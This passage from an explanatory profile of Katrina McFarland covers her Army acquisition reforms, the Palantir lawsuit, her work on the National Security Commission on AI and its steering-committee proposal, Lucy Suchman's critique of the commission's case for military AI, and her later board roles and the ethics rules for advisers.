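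The Army already had a Rapid Equipping Force, which answered urgent requests from units, usually in under six months, while a new helicopter could take decades. The new office was to handle projects that fell between those timescales, starting with electronic warfare, cyber operations and the survival of vehicles and troops. Army Secretary Eric Fanning said the office wouldn't build a new helicopter but might fix an existing one's capability if it was no longer good enough, according to the Washington Examiner's *Army launches new office to speed up tech purchases*.

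Suppose an enemy finds a way to jam the radios on that helicopter. Under the normal process, a request for new radios would pass through several layers of staff, and each could ask for another study. The Rapid Capabilities Office could build a few prototypes, let soldiers try them early, and take the results straight to a board of directors. Fanning chaired the board, and its members included McFarland and General Mark Milley, the Army's chief of staff. The board could make all the decisions on buying, testing and fielding, according to Federal News Network's *Army sets up office to speed up electronic warfare, cyber buys*.

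This saves time by removing reviews that might catch mistakes. McFarland's answer was that the office needed staff who could "identify and understand risk well" and senior leaders close enough to guide them (Lopez, 2016, *Acquisition official to retire, will leave legacy of advancement*). That's sensible for a handful of projects, but it would be hard to extend to the whole Army, because a secretary and a chief of staff have limited time.

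Fanning had promised the office at his confirmation hearing and ordered its creation, though the same profile says that McFarland "spearheaded" it. McFarland said it was clear when she arrived that the Army wanted one. She helped launch it and sat on its board, which first met on 26 September 2016, five weeks before she retired.

The profile also wrongly credits her with helping the Air Force set up its own Rapid Capabilities Office while she was assistant secretary of defense. Tanya Skeen, who later directed the Army's office, joined the Air Force one as chief engineer in 2004, eight years before the Senate confirmed McFarland, according to Purdue University's *Tanya M. Skeen*. McFarland may have supported or advised the Air Force office later. The Army did at least learn from that office, since Skeen said the Army's charter copied it directly, MilitarySpot reported.

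According to Defense News' *Army Rapid Capabilities Office is getting a new name and mission* (2019), a new charter in December 2018 moved the office from quick prototypes for commanders in the field to larger projects for the Army's modernization command, and it became the Rapid Capabilities and Critical Technologies Office. The change came little more than two years after the launch, too soon to judge the promise of delivery within five years.

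### Fewer briefings for managers on track

McFarland also tried to save time on ordinary programs. Army managers spent a lot of time explaining themselves to headquarters, Congress and officials who were new to their jobs. She thought this was partly because the Army had no standard way of agreeing on how a program was doing, and she meant her program management reviews to provide one. If a manager could show that a program was on track, she told Lopez, "I don't ask them to come in." Others with a say in the program had agreed to the same rule.

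For the radar's manager, this might mean replacing a slow supplier without first briefing six offices. This is risky because the manager also supplies much of the evidence that the program is going well. If the antenna starts to overheat in early tests, a hopeful manager may call it a minor fault and not tell headquarters until it has become expensive to fix.

As a safeguard, McFarland required managers to keep showing that they were on track in order to retain their freedom. Whether that works depends on the evidence she asked for, and the profile doesn't say what measures she used or at what point managers had to report back. She left before anyone could compare results. The Department of Defense's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* of November 2025 similarly combines less oversight of testing with continuous access to program performance data.

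Army accounts differ on how many people McFarland supervised. *Army's top technology executive Katrina McFarland visits Picatinny* (Calloway, 2016) gave more than 36,000 acquisition professionals in July, while McFarland herself gave about 68,000 in November. The lower figure is probably the trained acquisition workforce, and the higher one may include other staff under her office, but neither account explains the difference.

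### The Palantir suit and her retirement

On 30 June 2016 the software company Palantir sued over the Army's plan for a new version of its main system for processing and sharing battlefield intelligence. The company argued that the Army would pay for custom development without properly considering products already on sale, including Palantir's own. A federal court ruled for Palantir on 31 October, and an appeals court upheld the decision in 2018. The Army had broken a law that requires agencies to find out first whether commercial products can meet their needs, according to Justia's *Palantir USG, Inc. v. United States* (2018).

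The case involves McFarland's office, but her predecessor, Heidi Shyu, recommended issuing the disputed request for bids in December 2015, according to Justia's *PALANTIR USG, INC. v. USA*. McFarland inherited the plan and led the office while the Army defended it in court. The court records cited here do not tie her personally to the decision.

She retired on 1 November 2016, the day after the ruling, although the Pentagon officially lists her in the Defense post until January 2017. She had known the job would be short, because political appointees normally leave when a new president takes over. Cox (2016), in *Army Acquisition Chief Retires After Nine Months on the Job*, reported that her principal deputy, Steffanie Easter, took charge of the office until the Senate confirmed a successor.

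## Advising on artificial intelligence and sitting on boards since 2017

The Army lost the Palantir case because it had not properly checked whether suitable software was already commercially available. McFarland returned to that problem as a member of the NSCAI, speaking publicly about how a department used to buying ships and missiles could buy AI from commercial firms.

### The commission and its members

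In the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019, Congress asked the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) how the United States should develop AI for national security. According to the commission's own list, the armed services, intelligence and commerce committees of the House and Senate nominated twelve of its 15 commissioners, two per committee. The Secretary of Defense nominated two more and the Secretary of Commerce one. Jim Inhofe, then the Republican chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, nominated McFarland, whom President Obama had appointed to her Pentagon post.

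Eric Schmidt, a former Google executive, chaired the commission, and Robert Work, a former Deputy Secretary of Defense, was vice chair. The other members included technology executives, university scientists and a researcher from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. McFarland brought long experience of buying military equipment. The selection process gave both parties a say but did not ensure a place for critics of military AI.

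### Why the Pentagon struggles to buy AI

McFarland gave her fullest account in an interview with Federal News Network a few months before the commission's final report. The host, Tom Temin, suggested that many firms with useful AI had never worked for the government, so officials wanted a way to deal with them without applying every provision of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main federal rulebook for purchases. McFarland agreed, saying that engineering and physics limit what buyers can do, but that the process around them was decades old and needed to change.

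Suppose the Marines want software that helps the hypothetical radar tell a small drone from a bird. A firm with forty employees already sells such software to airports and releases a better version every three months. No reform can remove the need to test the software by flying drones past the radar. But the Marine Corps may also need two years to write a formal requirement, get money into the budget and award a contract. By then the firm will have released eight newer versions, and the contract may still describe the one it was selling when the process began.

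A large contractor can wait two years and has lawyers and accountants who know the rules. The small firm has to pay its staff in the meantime. It would probably benefit most from a small paid trial, access to real radar data and an early answer on whether a larger order will follow.

In September 2020, the commission published a notice in the Federal Register (2020) inviting small and medium-sized AI firms to suggest how the government should work with the private sector and support commercial innovation. McFarland, who wanted the government to become "a better customer", said the replies came to more than 83 pages and that commissioners were interviewing some of the firms. This is a modest amount of evidence for a national inquiry. Firms hoping to sell to the government had an interest in making sales easier, but they were also best placed to describe the obstacles.

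McFarland said the answers might lead to changes in laws, regulations, training or culture, but she didn't name a rule she would change. Speaking of her own career, she said she had known that "impediments" kept her from some of the technology she needed, but "I didn't realize how great the impediments were." She had been the department's senior acquisition adviser for almost five years. If she underestimated the problem, the firms that gave up or never bid were probably hard to see from headquarters. She was encouraged that some "pockets" of government had worked out ways to adopt new technology, and she wanted others to copy them.

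### Risk and privacy

She was less specific about the dangers of AI. She told Temin that people needed to "understand and not fear AI", and that industry and academia could help get the most from it while reducing the risks to national security. She also described competition with other powers as a contest between democracy and authoritarianism.

OODA Loop's *Katharina McFarland on Winning in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* advertised a discussion with her about using AI for national security "while protecting privacy and our way of life". In the radio interview, she spoke about American values and ethical concerns but didn't propose privacy safeguards.

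In March 2020, the commission warned about a facial recognition program trained on publicly available pictures and about the use of phone location data to track people's movements. Its final report called for better tools to audit the government's use of AI, a task force on privacy and civil liberties, and a way for people to challenge government actions that involved AI. McFarland shared responsibility for that advice, but it doesn't necessarily reflect her personal views.

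### A steering committee for new technology

One of the commission's recommendations, a steering committee on emerging technology, is easier to connect with McFarland. She was the guest when Eye on A.I., a podcast hosted by the journalist Craig S. Smith, devoted its 20 May 2020 episode to the plan.

The plan appeared in NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020). The committee would have three co-chairs: the Deputy Secretary of Defense, the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the country's second-highest military officer) and the Principal Deputy Director of National Intelligence (the second-ranking official in the office that coordinates the intelligence agencies). They would assess new threats, guide investment and have the authority to get technology into use. The commission thought some technologies would otherwise not be prioritized.

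Suppose an intelligence agency learns that a rival is training drones to fly in a pattern that the Marines' radar misidentifies as a flock of birds. The radar's program manager may not have clearance to read the report, the program baseline doesn't cover the pattern, and the year's budget has no money for a fix. The radar would miss the drones even if everyone did their job properly. A committee that included senior defense and intelligence officials could act on the warning by pressing for a change to the program.

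Congress adopted the idea in stages. AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, reproduces the first version in *FY2021 NDAA, Division A, Title II, Subtitle C* (2021). It allowed the Secretary of Defense to create a committee of defense officials but gave the intelligence office no seat, omitting the connection the commission had wanted most. A year later Congress added that office and the three joint chairs, as AGORA's *FY2022 NDAA, Section 216* shows. The law still did not require the committee, and it tasked the committee with writing strategies and making recommendations, which was less authority than the commission had asked for.

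| Defense authorization act | Is the committee compulsory? | Chairs | Seat for the national intelligence office | End date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2021 | No | None specified | No | October 2024 |
| Fiscal 2022 | No | The three officials the NSCAI proposed | Yes | October 2025 |
| Fiscal 2026 | Yes, by 1 April 2026 | Deputy Secretary of Defense and Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs | No | December 2027 |

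McFarland told Temin that Congress had "largely" carried out the commission's recommendations, but Congress weakened at least one of them. The commission wanted the head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center to report directly to the Secretary of Defense. Congress chose the Deputy Secretary instead, and guaranteed that arrangement for only two years.

The committee in the last row of the table is the closest to a successor, but it has a different purpose. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) reported that lawmakers wanted senior officials to study the military implications of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people across a very wide range of tasks. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), the committee must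 plan for systems more advanced than any that exist, study what rivals are doing and consider how commanders could override AI. It covers AI and the technologies behind it, while the earlier committee also covered hypersonic weapons and biotechnology.

Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, found no public sign by 30 June 2026 that the department had set up the new committee or held a meeting. The law didn't require an announcement, so the committee may have been working privately. They also noted that it has no dedicated staff or budget and might meet only three or four times before its report is due on 31 January 2027. Senior members could easily leave the work to subordinates. The same risk would have applied to the NSCAI's version, because its three very senior chairs would also have been very busy.

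### The final report on military AI

The commission published its final report in March 2021 under the names of all 15 commissioners. The report doesn't separate McFarland's contribution to its advice on buying AI from anyone else's.

NSCAI's *Final Report* urged the Pentagon to lay the foundations for widespread use of AI by 2025. It called for shared computing and data systems, a workforce that understood digital technology, and faster ways to buy, budget for and oversee AI. The department would help pay for this by giving up some weapons poorly suited to a war fought with AI. The commission called the shortage of digital talent the greatest obstacle to meeting the 2025 goal, a concern similar to McFarland's earlier emphasis on training buyers. It also recommended doubling non-defense research funding each year until it reached $32 billion in 2026.

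Besides faster buying, the commission recommended stronger testing and, in each relevant agency, a senior official responsible for the safe use of AI. Commanders won't rely on a system that often fails, so weak testing could eventually slow adoption.

The Pentagon appears to have missed at least part of the 2025 goal. Basumallik and colleagues report that in the defense act passed that December, Congress was still ordering a standard way, due in June 2027, to assess the AI models the department already used. They also report that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave defense and intelligence officials 120 days to revise their buying processes so they could adopt the most advanced models quickly. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had summed up the priority as "speed wins" in his AI strategy memo of January 2026. The commission had also wanted speed, but had given more weight to testing.

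### Lucy Suchman's objection

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, thought the commission had started from assumptions it never examined. She explained why to Hendrix (2021), in *AI and National Security*, a month after the final report appeared.

Suchman's most serious argument concerned speed. The commission warned that AI would shorten military decisions from minutes to seconds and concluded that US forces needed more AI to keep up. She called this a self-fulfilling prophecy, because if one country automates its weapons to react faster, its rivals have a reason to do the same, and the faster weapons on both sides become a reason to automate further. She saw an arms race as a choice that benefits weapons sellers, and argued that governments should instead negotiate limits that slow fighting down and leave people time to think.

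The report's best answer is that the United States doesn't control the speed of an attack. Human operators can't handle a drone swarm, a missile salvo or an automated cyberattack without help from machines. Cheap AI is also available to terrorists and criminals, who wouldn't sign a treaty. The commission proposed talks with rivals about AI and crisis stability, international standards for AI weapons, and a commitment from Russia and China that only humans could authorize using nuclear weapons. But it rejected a global ban on autonomous weapons as neither feasible nor in the country's interest.

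This answer is convincing for air defense. The Marines have about two minutes to stop the low-flying missile described earlier, and slower American software would not give them more time. The answer is much less convincing for weapons that select people as targets. Suchman contrasted sorting pictures of cats and dogs, where almost everyone agrees on the right answer, with sorting combatants from civilians, where even people on the spot may not know. The commission said that autonomous weapons could comply with the laws of war if their makers designed and tested them properly and a human authorized their use. But testers need reliable answers to check a weapon's choices against, and more capable AI doesn't supply those answers where people lack them.

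### Public advisory posts

McFarland was still a director of SAIC in November 2026 and probably still sat on NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel. Most of her other posts had ended.

SAIC's *Definitive Proxy Statement* (April 2026) describes McFarland as a former chair of the National Academies' Board on Army Research and Development, through which outside scientists and engineers advise the Army on its research. One member listed in the National Academies' *Board on Army Research and Development* is a former Ford diesel engineer whose later firm worked on an engine for the Army's combat vehicles.

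The Army Science Board is a separate group of volunteers who advise the Army's leaders on technology. Inside Defense reported that Army Secretary Christine Wormuth nominated 20 new members and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin approved them, with retired Lieutenant General Michael Williamson as chair and McFarland as vice chair. SAIC calls her a former co-chair, but the Army's announcement is better evidence of her title. The board has continued without her, and the Department of Defense renewed it in 2026, according to the Federal Register's *Renewal of Department of Defense Federal Advisory Committees* (2026).

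NASA's panel reviews the safety of the agency's programs and reports to NASA and Congress. Congress created it after the Apollo 1 fire killed three astronauts in 1967. SAIC listed McFarland as a current member in April 2026. NASA lists her too, but its profile is weak evidence that she is still a member because it also places her on two boards she has left. SAIC and The Cipher Brief also name her as a director of the Procurement Round Table, a group of former officials concerned with federal purchasing.

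### Consulting and company boards

SAIC described McFarland in 2026 as a private consultant but did not name Blue Oryx, the firm that NDIA had listed her as leading. She may not have been consulting through that firm.

In 2017, McFarland joined the board of Engility, which supplied engineering and technical services to the government. SAIC bought Engility in January 2019, and she joined SAIC's board that year. SAIC is much larger, with about 23,000 employees and $7.3 billion in annual revenue, and sells computing, engineering and AI services to defense, intelligence and civilian agencies. SAIC's *Board of Directors* still listed her in November 2026.

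Directors choose and supervise a company's chief executive and approve its largest decisions. In April 2026 McFarland chaired SAIC's technology committee and the committee that recommends new directors. An outside search firm had identified one of that year's nominees, Paul Eremenko, whose company P-1 AI develops AI agents for engineering complex systems.

She was also a director from January 2021 to July 2024 of Transphorm, which made semiconductors for controlling electric power. From November 2021 to August 2023 she sat on the board of Virgin Orbit, which launched small satellites from a converted airliner and went bankrupt during her time there.

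### Rules for advisers who direct contractors

Suchman also disputed the commission's independence, saying its members had the expertise for the work but also an interest in more money for AI research. She didn't single out McFarland, but the ethics rules are relevant because McFarland was on SAIC's board for part of her time on the commission.

Outside experts on federal advisory committees usually serve as "special government employees", temporary officials who work no more than 130 days a year. They normally file a confidential financial report, which ethics officials compare with the committee's work. A criminal law bars them from taking part in a particular matter that would affect their own finances or those of a company they direct, unless they have a waiver or an exemption applies.

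If the Army Science Board had to compare two radios, one of them from SAIC, a member who was also a director of SAIC would ordinarily have to step aside. The rules would usually be looser if the board were discussing whether the Army should buy more commercial software, because that advice would affect hundreds of firms.

Officials who leave government can never represent a company before the government on a specific contract they worked on personally and substantially in office. Former senior officials must also wait at least a year before lobbying their old department. Neither rule stops them from joining a contractor's board in the meantime, as McFarland did with Engility.

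Broadband Breakfast's *National Security Commission on AI Votes Unanimously on Recommendations* (2020) reported that a federal court had ordered the NSCAI to open its meetings to the public and publish its records regularly. The commission held its first live-streamed meeting on 20 July 2020, four months after it proposed the steering committee, and unanimously approved all 35 recommendations.

SAIC classes McFarland as an independent director. In company filings, that term describes a director's ties to the company and its managers, so it doesn't cover her advice to the government. Holding both board and advisory posts doesn't show that she broke a rule either. To judge that, an ethics official would need to know which matters she worked on, what she disclosed and when she recused herself.
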